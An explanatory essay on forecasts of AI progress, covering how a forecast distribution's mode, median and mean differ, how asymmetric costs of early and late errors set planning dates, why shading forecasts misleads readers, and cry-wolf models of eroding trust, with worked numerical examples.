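# Error costs and optimistic bias in forecasts of AI progress

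## Two ways a forecast of AI progress can be wrong

Forecasts of AI progress are estimates of when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability, such as writing software without human help or doing any desk job. Governments use them to time regulation and spending, philanthropic funders to choose which research to support, and investors to value companies. At the end of 2026, published estimates differ unusually widely. Some forecasters expect machines to take over AI research in 2027, while researchers in one large survey put the automation of all occupations in 2098.

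If an event comes later than forecast, or never, people have spent money and lost credibility by preparing too soon or for nothing. If it comes sooner, they are unprepared. Forecasters and their critics disagree about what to do when one of these errors would do more harm than the other. Some would report honest probabilities and let decision-makers weigh the harms. Others would give early arrival extra weight. A third group would discount early dates because so many past ones failed, and a fourth would stop basing decisions on dates at all.

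### A date is short for a distribution

When someone says that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) will arrive in 2035, the year summarizes a range of possibilities. A careful forecaster assigns a probability to every possible arrival date and to AGI never arriving, and these probabilities make up the forecast distribution.

Take an invented forecaster who, at the end of 2026, gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance by the end of 2035. The milestone cannot arrive in the past but can be decades late, so the distribution is lopsided, with a steep climb and a long tail. One common curve of this shape is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows the familiar bell curve. Two points fix it, and the rest follows:

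| Chance that the milestone has arrived | By |
|---|---|
| 10% | end of 2028 |
| 25% | early 2031 |
| 50% | end of 2035 |
| 75% | late 2046 |
| 90% | mid-2067 |

Each row gives a quantile, the date before which a stated share of the probability falls. The 50% row is the median, 2035, a wait of 9 years. The spread of the logarithm of the wait is σ = ln(9/2)/1.28, or about 1.17. The mode, the single most likely date, is much earlier, at 9 × e^(−σ²), or about 2.3 years out. That makes 2029 the most likely calendar year, though with only about 7.5% of the probability. The mean wait is 9 × e^(σ²/2), or about 18 years, because the very late outcomes raise the average, and that gives 2044. The same forecast can therefore be correctly reported as 2029, 2035 or 2044, depending on whether the mode, median or mean is used.

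The person who quotes 2029 would mislead most, because the forecaster thinks it more than 80% likely that 2029 will end without the milestone. If the forecaster gives "never" any probability, there is no mean date, but there can still be a median. For example, if the curve above describes only 80% of the forecaster's belief and the other 20% goes to "never", the median moves to the start of 2040.

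The difference between mode and median has caused trouble in practice. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had by then moved to 2028, but the group kept the story in 2027 because that was still his modal year. A scenario written by repeatedly asking what is most likely to happen next will tend to run even earlier, because each step has some chance of a long delay and a chain of best guesses leaves out all of those delays.

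The long tail also has a cause specific to AI. The AI Futures Project, answering a reader's question about its model, pointed out that computing power and research staff grow more slowly further into the future. If the milestone has not been reached by the time growth slows, each later year brings less progress toward it, so the remaining probability is spread thinly over many years.

A single outcome cannot settle whether a forecaster was any good. If 2028 passes without the milestone, that does not make the 10% forecast wrong, and neither would the milestone's arrival. Calibration can be checked over many forecasts. About one in ten of the events to which someone gives 10% should happen, and about seven in ten of those given 70%. Nobody has such a tally for AGI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the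 research organisation RAND, that no forecast of AGI's arrival has yet come due in a way that would allow one.

### Too early, too late, and who pays

A forecast is too early if it overestimates progress, so that the event comes later than forecast or not at all. It is too late if it underestimates progress and the event comes sooner. When the forecast is a distribution, the date of the event is usually compared with the median, though missing the median by a year is a poor reason to call a forecaster mistaken. If the event happens before 2060, it shows that a forecast of 2060 was too late, but no one can know that the forecast was too early until 2060 has passed.

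Either error mostly harms people other than the forecaster. A government that acts on a too-early date may write rules for systems that do not yet exist. Sarma and colleagues write that such rules can impose compliance burdens that large firms bear more easily than start-ups, hinder open-source development, and keep some research from starting. If the date is too late, a government that relies on it may have no safeguards in place when dangerous capabilities arrive. It may also be unable to help displaced workers, since expanding retraining and unemployment insurance takes years of legislative and administrative work.

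Funders and researchers face the same problem on a smaller scale. If the forecast date is too early, a foundation can end up funding quick projects at the expense of slow ones, and a student can drop a doctorate that there was ample time to finish. If the date is too late, a long research programme can finish after the systems it was meant to make safe are already running. Investors can lose money either way, by paying for data centres years ahead of demand or by holding shares in firms whose work AI has taken over.

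A wrong forecast mainly hurts the forecaster's reputation. If someone predicts an early year and it passes without the event, the mistake is public, and people may discount that person's next warning too. A forecast that is too late is proven wrong only when the event happens, and by then people will probably be more concerned with the event than with who failed to predict it.

### Optimistic bias

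A single forecast that puts a milestone too early is an error, while optimistic bias is a systematic tendency to expect milestones sooner than they arrive or tasks to be easier than they are.

Overconfidence is a different error from optimistic bias. A forecaster is overconfident when their intervals are too narrow, whether those intervals are early or late. Someone who gives an 80% interval of 2050 to 2055 for something that arrives in 2035 is overconfident, and their forecast is too late. Someone who gives 2027 to 2060 for each of twenty milestones, nearly all of which arrive in the 2050s, has wide enough intervals but has centred them much too early. Correcting an optimistic bias means moving the whole distribution later, which lowers the chance of arrival in the next couple of years, whereas correcting overconfidence by widening the distribution around the same median raises that chance.

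Optimistic bias can also be confused with hope, but people who expect AI soon don't always expect it to go well. When the AI Futures Project brought its dates forward in November 2026, Kokotajlo wrote that he was "scared, sad, and angry", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *thezvi* (2026). In other cases, early dates and hope do go together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares AI experts, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and the general public. The superforecasters' median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, the experts' was 2030 and the public's was 2037. The groups with earlier dates were also more likely to expect AI to be good for the United States over the next twenty years (69.8% of superforecasters, 57.5% of experts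 and 42.0% of the public). So a forecaster's mood is a poor guide to the direction of his or her errors. In what follows, a bias is "optimistic" if it makes dates too early, whatever the forecaster feels about them.

### Where the forecasts stand

Forecast dates for AI milestones come from several sources. Academic researchers answer surveys, such as those the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016. They know the technology, but few have a track record in forecasting. Superforecasters do have track records, mostly on geopolitical questions, but usually know less about AI. Open platforms such as Metaculus collect probabilities from anyone who wants to contribute, combine them, and score them when a question resolves. Modelling groups such as the AI Futures Project extrapolate measured trends, and their forecasts can change a lot depending on a few uncertain parameters.

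The heads of AI companies see systems that outsiders do not, but they also sell those systems. The developer Anthropic, for instance, has predicted that "powerful AI", a system more capable than Nobel laureates in most relevant fields, will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged this prediction unlikely to come true. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found none of them especially reliable.

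The AI Futures Project forecast below comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) and gives the group's view as of 10 November. The group had moved its dates later during 2025 and then earlier again. AI Impacts published its latest survey, also cited below, in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. According to a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the survey had a 10% response rate, the analysis included 1,580 respondents, and the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies.

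| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 ‒ Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher: an AI company would sooner rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team working without AI | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| The same | Top-expert-dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Presumably the same |
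| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, June 2026 | Most panelists agree that a commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Median 2050; 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 | That it happens before 2100, to which the median expert gives 80% |
| Metaculus, early 2026, as Sarma and colleagues report it | The platform's own checkable criteria for AGI, a lower bar than many definitions | Median about 2033 | None reported |
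| AI Impacts survey, September 2026, as Portfolio reports it | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 | Science continues undisrupted (wording of the 2023 round) |
| The same | Every occupation can be automated | 50% by 2098 | The same |

Much of the spread comes from the middle column. AI Impacts' survey shows this best because its dates for machines doing every task and every occupation come from the same pool of respondents, yet lie 56 years apart. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the dates from the 2023 round as 2047 and 2116. The gap is hard to interpret as a belief about the world, since a machine that does every task more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to automating all labour requiring economic deployment as well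 as capability, but AI Impacts defines it by whether machines *could be built* to do the work. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large.

Smaller changes in wording also matter. AI Impacts asks some people how likely arrival is by a given year and others by what year arrival reaches a given probability. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts forecasts by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same. Under a loose definition, the event may already have happened. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about a system that handles "a wide range" of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought it already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The sample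 is small, but "a wide range" is a lower bar than "every occupation".

Comparing one group's dates over time carries the same risk. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave mid-2028 as Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. That milestone is easier to reach than the superhuman researcher, so comparing mid-2028 with the November forecast of 2027 understates how far the group's forecast had moved.

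The last column changes the dates too. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 is a median only for the futures in which AGI comes before 2100. Multiplying through by the 80% gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median falls somewhere in the late 2050s. (This is rough, because medians of separate answers do not multiply exactly.)

The condition "no substantial deliberate slowdown" works the same way. Suppose a forecaster gives the superhuman researcher a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down and 10% if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown is 25% likely. The overall chance is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10% = 47.5%. Arrival by the end of 2027 is now slightly unlikely, even though the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed. And if governments or companies do slow down, a late arrival will not show that the conditional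 forecast was too early, because that forecast applied only if nobody slowed down.

Definitions and conditions explain only part of the gap between the forecasts. Top-expert-dominating AI is, if anything, a more demanding standard of skill than the Forecasting Research Institute's, which requires only the 90th percentile. Yet the AI Futures Project gives it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the expert panel's answers imply roughly a 20% chance of meeting the Institute's standard by 2039. The panel's requirements on cost and agreement among its members would add some delay, but hardly a decade.

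Timing explains some of the gap. The panel answered in April and May, while the AI Futures Project was reacting to a later report in which METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. But in August Kokotajlo had already given the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Mowshowitz, who also had the METR report, puts the chance of that milestone in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, which is close to the AI Futures Project's forecast and far from the panel's.

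In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute roughly half of the variation in the panel's early forecasts, across all questions, to disagreement between experts and roughly half to uncertainty within each expert's own answers.

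## The case for reporting honest probabilities and weighing costs separately

Even when nobody disputes a forecast, its probability distribution is wide, and someone has to decide how to act on it. One view, which meteorologists and statisticians have developed in most detail, treats forecasting and deciding as separate jobs. Forecasters report their beliefs as probabilities, and the people whom an error would harm decide how early to prepare. Forecasters mix the two jobs when they shade a forecast, which means reporting a date or probability that differs from what they believe, because of the effect the report will have.

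In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Murphy (1993) distinguished three ways in which a forecast can be good: it can match the forecaster's own judgement, match what later happens, or benefit the people who use it. Someone who expects an AI milestone in 2035 but announces 2028 to prompt a government to act gives up the match with their own judgement to benefit users. The main argument against this is that a forecast has many users, who face different costs from errors, so a date adjusted to suit one of them misleads the rest.

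### When a probability is high enough to act on

The simplest decision is whether to buy protection against an event. Suppose protection costs C whether or not the event happens, and prevents a loss of L if it does. If the event has probability p, going without protection costs pL on average. Protection is therefore worth buying when C is less than pL, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L.

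Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, explains this rule for users of weather forecasts and collects estimates of C/L from earlier research. The ratio is about 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. At a 10% chance of damaging weather, the raisin grower should therefore protect the crop, but the road crew should not grit. If a forecaster raised the announced chance to 30% for the raisin grower's sake, the road crew would grit, which on average would cost more than it saved.

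Richardson also measured what users gain from choosing their own thresholds, using five-day rain forecasts for the winter of 2001–02. A yes-or-no forecast gave users with a ratio near 0.3 up to 40% of the savings of a perfect forecast, but users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 gained nothing from it. Probability forecasts helped every user more and were useful across a much wider range of ratios. Part of that gain came from better information, since the probabilities drew on many runs of the weather model and the yes-or-no forecast on only one. But the same probabilities were much less useful when Richardson applied a single threshold to everyone.

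The same rule applies to AI. A labour ministry might be able to have a retraining scheme ready by the end of 2028 for $2 million, and would lose $40 million if the milestone arrived by then without it. The ministry's threshold is 5%, so the invented forecaster's 10% is enough to justify the spending. A firm that would pay the same $2 million to avoid a loss of $8 million has a threshold of 25%, so it should wait and look at the forecast again next year.

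Richardson names two limiting assumptions in this model: users can express all the consequences as numbers, and they care only about their long-run average cost. A long-run average suits a road crew that makes its decision every winter, but an AI milestone arrives once, and a ministry that could not recover from the loss might sensibly pay for protection at a probability well below C/L. The ministry can account for this by lowering its threshold, so the forecaster has no reason to raise the probability.

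The rule also needs reliable probabilities. Weather forecasters can compare their 10% forecasts with thousands of past days and relabel them as 15% if the event happened on 15% of those days. Nobody can do this for AGI, so an honest 10% may still be badly wrong. Shading does not help, because it adds a deliberate error to any existing error.

### Choosing a date to plan for

Many decisions about AI concern when to be ready, such as the year by which a safety research programme should finish. The best single planned date, d, depends on the loss function, which assigns a penalty based on how far d falls before or after the arrival date, T.

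Squared loss is (d − T)², where d is the chosen date and T is the date of the event, so a ten-year miss is penalized a hundred times as heavily as a one-year miss. The expected loss is lowest where its derivative, 2(d − E[T]), is zero, which puts d at the mean. Absolute loss is the number of years between d and T. Moving d one day later increases this loss by a day if the event has already happened by d and reduces it by a day if it has not. These effects balance when the two cases are equally likely, so the best date is the median. If only a near-exact hit counts, the best date is the middle of the most likely short interval, which is close to the mode.

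Gneiting (2009) sets out these results in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*. For the invented forecaster, the three loss functions give 2044, 2035 and 2029.

None of these rules treats a late arrival differently from an early one. Suppose now that each year by which the event precedes the planned date costs a, and each year by which it follows costs b. The expected cost of planning for d is

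C(d) = a × E[max(d − T, 0)] + b × E[max(T − d, 0)].

Let F(d) be the probability that the event has happened by d, and consider moving d slightly later. With probability F(d) the event has already happened, and the cost rises at the rate a. With probability 1 − F(d) it has not, and the cost falls at the rate b. The net rate of change is

C′(d) = a × F(d) − b × (1 − F(d)).

This is zero when F(d) = b/(a + b). It is negative for earlier dates and positive for later ones, so the cost is lowest at the date that satisfies this equation.

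If a and b are equal, the best planning date is again the median. If a = 9 and b = 1, it is the date before which arrival has a 10% chance, which for the invented forecaster is the end of 2028. Someone with those costs should plan for 2028, while the forecaster still reports a median of 2035. The two dates are compatible because the median expresses only a belief about AI, while the planning date also depends on the costs of error.

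The difference in cost is large. Count one year of being ready too soon as one unit. On the invented curve, planning for the end of 2028 has an expected cost of about 17 units, planning for the median about 32, and planning for the mean about 79. Other users, with other costs, should take other dates from the same curve:

| Cost of a year unprepared : cost of a year ready too soon | Plan for the date with this chance of arrival before it | Date |
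|---|---|---|
| 9 : 1 | 10% | end of 2028 |
| 3 : 1 | 25% | early 2031 |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | end of 2035 |
| 1 : 3 | 75% | late 2046 |

A government responsible for safeguards might belong in the first row, and a company that would go bankrupt while waiting for customers might belong in the last.

The rule still works if the forecaster thinks the milestone may never arrive, provided the user stops counting costs at some distant year so that the total stays finite. A 20% chance of "never" delays the invented forecaster's median by about four years, but it delays the 10% date by only a few months, to the spring of 2029. People who would be badly harmed by being late therefore have less reason, before acting, to settle whether the milestone will ever arrive.

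### Rational errors that look like bias

Economists reached the same mathematics by asking whether professional forecasters are rational. Many forecasters fail the usual test, which assumes squared loss. Under that assumption, a rational forecaster's errors should average zero, and nothing the forecaster knew at the time should predict them.

In business and economics, forecasting errors in one direction often cost more than equal errors in the other. In *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*, first published in 1969, Granger (2001) suggested that forecasters allow for this by adding a constant to their usual prediction. Their forecasts would then be deliberately wrong in the same direction on average, to make the more costly errors less likely.

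Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, showed that a constant bias is not quite enough, because when costs are lopsided the best amount of bias depends on how uncertain the forecaster is. For costs that rise in a straight line on each side, they obtained the quantile rule derived above, which holds for a distribution of any shape. They also considered a loss that rises roughly in a straight line on one side and exponentially on the other. If the forecast distribution is a bell curve, the best prediction under that loss differs from the mean by an amount proportional to the variance.

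The invented forecaster might have a more confident colleague whose median is also 2035 but whose spread σ is 0.5 instead of 1.17. With costs of nine to one, the first forecaster should plan for the end of 2028 and the colleague for the autumn of 2031. Anyone who saw only the two planning dates would conclude that the first forecaster expected faster progress, when the only difference is that the first is less sure.

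Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested how much of forecasters' apparent irrationality unequal error costs could explain. They studied 108 people who had each forecast American economic growth for at least 20 quarters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Ninety of them had underestimated growth on average. When the researchers assumed symmetric squared loss, their test rejected rationality for close to 30% of the forecasters, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance if all were rational. When they allowed the costs of over- and underestimating to differ, the rejection rate fell to about 5%.

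This did not require very unequal costs. Most of the estimates implied that overestimating growth was between equally costly and a little more than twice as costly as underestimating it.

A critic could invent costs to excuse any error. Elliott and colleagues limited this danger by requiring one ratio of costs to explain all the patterns they tested in a person's errors. A forecaster who ignored last quarter's mistake might fail this test because the ratio that explains their average error doesn't explain why their mistakes repeat. But Elliott and colleagues warn that the test has little power with so few forecasts per person, so passing it is weak evidence of rationality.

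They also looked at a much smaller survey that listed each forecaster's type of employer. Assuming symmetric costs, the test rejected rationality for none of the six academics, one of the twelve industry forecasters and six of the fifteen from banks. One would expect this if the errors came from the forecasters' business interests, though the groups are tiny.

A forecaster whose published AI dates keep proving too early does not necessarily hold overly optimistic beliefs. The forecaster may have accurate beliefs but publish earlier dates because preparing too late seems worse than preparing too early. Critics cannot tell which is true from the dates alone, and a forecaster who says after several failures that the dates were always meant as warnings cannot prove it. If the forecaster had published probabilities, others could check their calibration and grade them with a proper scoring rule,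 under which forecasters expect the best score by reporting what they believe.

### Why readers cannot undo the shading

Suppose the invented forecaster decides that governments matter most and publishes 2028 as "the forecast". The company that should plan for 2046 cannot work out that date from the published one, because 2028 could be the 10% point of a wide distribution or the median of a much earlier one. Readers would need to know both what the forecaster believes and which costs the forecaster had in mind, but they have only a single number.

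Shading can also harm the readers it is meant to help. A ministry that has nine-to-one costs and knows the planning rule might mistake the shaded date of 2028 for an honest median. Assuming a distribution of the same shape, it would calculate that its 10% date is June 2027. The forecaster gives the milestone only about a 0.5% chance of arriving by then. The ministry would rush its preparations because it and the forecaster had both adjusted for the same cost.

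Subtracting the amount a group usually shades may not correct its forecasts, because the right amount changes with uncertainty, as Christoffersen and Diebold showed, and the costs may change as well. Wang and Lee (2014), in *Asymmetric loss in the Greenbook and the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, estimated the costs implied by the forecasts of the Federal Reserve's staff and of private economists over successive periods. Both the size and the direction of the asymmetry varied over time, so a correction fitted to one period could make the next period's forecasts worse. If a forecaster announced exactly how far he or she had moved the date, readers could move it back, and the shading would achieve nothing.

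Even without deliberate shading, a single number means little unless the forecaster says which feature of the distribution it represents. Gneiting showed this with a simulation of 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset's value. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the values and forecast the true mean each day. An "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician had by far the lowest squared error. But the pessimist had the lowest absolute error, at 0.96 to the statistician's 0.97, and the optimist had the lowest relative error (the absolute error divided by the forecast), at 0.87 to the statistician's 0.97.

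The values in the simulation were skewed, as AI arrival dates are, so their mean lay far from their median, and the statistician gave a good forecast of a different feature from the one the scoring rewarded. A forecaster with the same knowledge who also knew the measure in advance could have matched or beaten everyone on squared, absolute and relative error by giving a different number for each. Gneiting concludes that anyone who requests a single-number forecast must either announce how it will be scored or name the feature wanted, such as the mean or a particular quantile. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) offers the same two remedies and notes that without them it is rarely clear which feature to report. A question like "When will AGI arrive?" specifies neither a scoring method nor a feature.

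### Readers who hear only one date

All this assumes that readers will use a distribution if they get one, but many remember only a year, and a title like *AI 2027* encourages that.

An honest median seems to do harm if a minister with nine-to-one costs will remember only one number. A minister who hears 2035 plans for 2035 and faces an expected cost of 32 units, compared with 17 if the forecaster had said 2028. On this argument, the forecaster sets the minister's planning date whether they want to or not, so they may as well choose one with a lower expected cost.

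The calculation is right for that minister but not for a published forecast, which also reaches people in the other rows of the table. It also requires the forecaster to predict how an audience will react, and that reaction can favour shading in either direction. Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, changed the weather model so that people stop heeding warnings when too many prove false. In their simplest version, the share of people who obey a warning equals the probability at which the forecaster issues one. If protection costs very little compared with the loss, the ordinary rule is to warn at a probability near zero, but the best threshold in this version is 1/√3, or about 58%.

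A forecaster worried about complacency would therefore move dates earlier, and one worried about lost credibility would hold warnings back. Roulston and Smith say that the real relation between false alarms and compliance is poorly understood even for weather, so both would be guessing. In their model, only the threshold for issuing a warning changes, not the forecaster's probability.

A forecaster can better answer the objection by publishing several quantiles together with the decision rule, in words short enough to quote. The invented forecaster could write, "There is an even chance by 2035 and a one-in-ten chance by the end of 2028. If a year of being unprepared would be nine times as bad for you as a year of being ready too soon, plan for 2028." The minister gets the early date, the company can find a later one, and both can distinguish what the forecaster believes from what the forecaster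 advises. A newspaper may still print only one of the years, but either year would have a stated meaning that readers could check.

Forecasters can still give advice, and some know more than their readers about the costs of preparing late. They can publish their estimate of those costs as a separate figure, so that readers can criticize it separately. Someone who advises a single ministry and knows its costs can leave out the distribution and say "be ready by the end of 2028". This is sound advice for the ministry, and it misleads only if someone repeats it as a forecast of when the milestone will arrive.

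## The case for giving early arrival extra weight

People who would be badly hurt by a late warning can plan for early arrival without changing the forecast. Some writers on AI risk go beyond private planning and argue that people should speak up about a danger and start working on it while it is still unlikely, because missing it would do far more harm than a false alarm.

Katja Grace, the lead author of AI Impacts' survey, makes the argument with Aesop's shepherd boy on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than answering a false alarm, she writes, then up to ninety-nine false alarms are worth it to stop one attack. If each response counts as one unit and the flock as a hundred, ninety-nine wasted responses and one useful one add up to a hundred units, as much as the flock is worth, so the village is better off with any fewer false alarms. This applies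 the weather forecasters' cost–loss rule to a series of alarms, and under that rule the boy should shout whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%.

The hundredfold ratio is only an illustration, and Roulston and Smith got a tenfold ratio when they priced the fable in modern money. Answering an alarm costs six villagers an hour's work each at $10, or $60 in total, and a wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs them $600. At that ratio the boy should shout whenever the chance of a wolf is at least 10%, and as many as nine alarms in ten could be false. Nobody has comparable prices for AI. Neighbours with fewer sheep at stake would also stop coming sooner than the shepherd would like.

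Grace mainly objects to how people treat warnings that come to nothing. Several people have asked her whether AI safety researchers "cried wolf" about some earlier GPT model. She knows of nobody who did, but she thinks that rushing to deny it concedes that a single mistaken warning would be shameful. People who see real risks may then keep quiet to save their credibility for a more certain danger. Yet someone who warns of events with a 5% chance should expect nineteen out of twenty not to happen. Grace admits that this reasoning could excuse an alarmist forever, so she proposes collecting many predictions from a person or movement and scoring them.

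### Waiting for a clear sign

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2017 that forecasters who stay quiet about AGI until the evidence is stronger would wait too long. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students fill in questionnaires while smoke entered the room. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

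Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back more from fear of looking foolish than from doubt that there is a fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but when it rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can leave without embarrassment.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" argues that no clear warning will come before AGI, because people will be able to dispute every sign short of AGI itself. Even the inventors of earlier technologies misjudged how close they were. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. When researchers don't yet see how to build something, it feels much the same to them whether it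 is two years away or fifty. Anyone who waits for experts to agree before preparing is therefore likely to start too late.

Wright and Fermi are hand-picked cases of experts who expected too long a wait. Yudkowsky grants that people also said flight was decades away when it really was. His examples show that an expert's "fifty years" is weak evidence of a long wait, but they give no reason to expect a short one. He doesn't claim otherwise, because he thinks people can rarely predict the timing of such developments with confidence more than a year or two ahead. His prediction of lasting disagreement has held up so far, as published forecasts are still decades apart. The embarrassment has faded more than he expected, now that AI companies announce early dates.

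The computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed watching for "canaries", achievements that would show AGI was getting close, and worrying only when they appeared. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, points out that this plan depends on having ample time between the canaries and AGI. If safeguards take five years to build and a canary appears two years before AGI, someone who starts building them only when it appears will finish three years after AGI arrives, even if the canary is reliable.

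Governments face a similar problem with evidence of harm, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society vulnerable. The report does not rank the two errors or recommend a policy.

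Grace's calculation depends partly on how hard a mistaken response is to undo. Villagers who answer a false alarm lose an hour, but a bad law can do harm every year until someone repeals it. If each false alarm does ten units of harm instead of one, avoiding a loss of a hundred units justifies only nine false alarms.

### Planning early, speaking loudly and shading

Writers who want to "lean early" can mean different things. The invented forecaster, who gives the milestone a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, could plan for an early quantile by advising a ministry to have safeguards ready by then. The forecaster could also publicize the small probability by giving repeated interviews about it. Or the forecaster could shade the forecast by announcing that the milestone will arrive in 2028.

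Grace defends speaking loudly, but she calls the lying of the boy who cried wolf "poor form", and her proposal to score people's predictions makes little sense unless they report what they believe. Yudkowsky defends early action but doesn't name a date or a quantile. He suggests that anyone who means to work on AI safety "later" should spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best scheme they can, do some useful work on it, and publish it. Roulston and Smith would adjust the threshold for a warning according to the audience's reaction, but they would not adjust the stated probability. None of these writers defends announcing an earlier date than one believes.

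Listeners can still mistake emphasis for confidence. Someone who hears about 2028 every week may reasonably conclude that the forecaster expects the milestone that year, and will think the forecast failed if it hasn't arrived by 2029. The forecaster can reply that the chance was only one in ten, but this is convincing only if every warning included that number. Campaigners may be tempted to drop it because "probably not by 2028" is a poor slogan, and repeated warnings about an unlikely date then have the same effect as shading the forecast.

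### Where effort may count for more

Another reason to give early scenarios more weight is that an additional researcher might make more difference in them. If AGI comes soon, few people will have worked on making it safe, and they will have had little time, whereas thousands more may have joined them if it arrives decades later. Yudkowsky makes a similar point when he writes that once everyone agrees it is time to act, the work will probably no longer be neglected, and those who waited will have waited "until sadly late to help".

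To compare projects on this basis, one multiplies the probability of each scenario by the difference the work would make in it. The invented forecaster gives a 25% chance of arrival by early 2031 and 75% to everything later, including never. Suppose one project helps only if arrival is early, a rival helps only if it is late, and the early project would do three times as much good in its scenario as the rival would in the other. The two are equally valuable, because 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1. If the early project would do more than three times as much good, it is the better choice, even though early arrival is only a third as likely.

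Short deadlines also reduce what anyone can achieve. If the early project takes three years, it will be finished at the end of 2029, and the invented forecaster gives a 17% chance that the milestone will already have arrived by then. The project then helps only if the milestone arrives between its completion and early 2031, which has a probability of about 8%. It would now need to do about ten times as much good as its rival to be worth choosing. The argument from influence therefore supports quick work on early scenarios but gives little support to slow work. It also weakens as more people accept it, because early scenarios stop being neglected.

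Nobody has measured these multiples for AI safety work, so an enthusiast can pick one that justifies almost any choice. Even a well-founded multiple would change only what a researcher works on, not the forecast.

### When each false alarm costs some trust

Grace's ninety-nine false alarms are worth raising only if the village responds to the hundredth alarm as readily as to the first. If each false alarm instead makes villagers 10% less likely to respond, the share who still respond after n false alarms is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 35% after ten and 12% after twenty.

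Keep the flock at 100 units and a response at 1, and let only those who respond pay. The false alarms then cost

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ = 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ),

and the real alarm that follows saves 99 × 0.9ⁿ. The saving is larger as long as 0.9ⁿ is above 10/109, which holds for up to 22 false alarms. After twenty of them and one real attack, the village is about 3 units better off than if nobody had ever shouted. Had trust held, it would have been 79 units better off.

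A boy who merely wants the village to break even could raise all 22, but he would do better to save some trust for warnings of which he is surer. Suppose he knows that another wolf will come later and that he will certainly see it. If he shouts now and is wrong, each villager who still listens wastes 1 unit, and the later warning loses a tenth of the 99 units it would have saved. A false alarm therefore costs 10.9 units and a correct one saves 99. With probability p that there is a wolf now, shouting is worthwhile if

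99 × p > 10.9 × (1 − p),

or when p is above about 10%. Without the loss of trust the threshold was 1%. Other rates of decay give these results:

| Fall in response per false alarm | Still responding after 10 | After 20 | Most false alarms worth raising before one real attack | Lowest chance worth an alarm if a certain one will follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 99 | 1% |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 68 | 2% |
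| 5% | 60% | 36% | 34 | 6% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 22 | 10% |
| 20% | 11% | 1% | 13 | 17% |

Staying quiet to protect credibility makes sense only if a better-founded warning will come later, while there is still time to act on it. Yudkowsky denies that such a warning will come for AGI. If he is right, a forecaster gains nothing by staying quiet, and the threshold falls back toward 1%.

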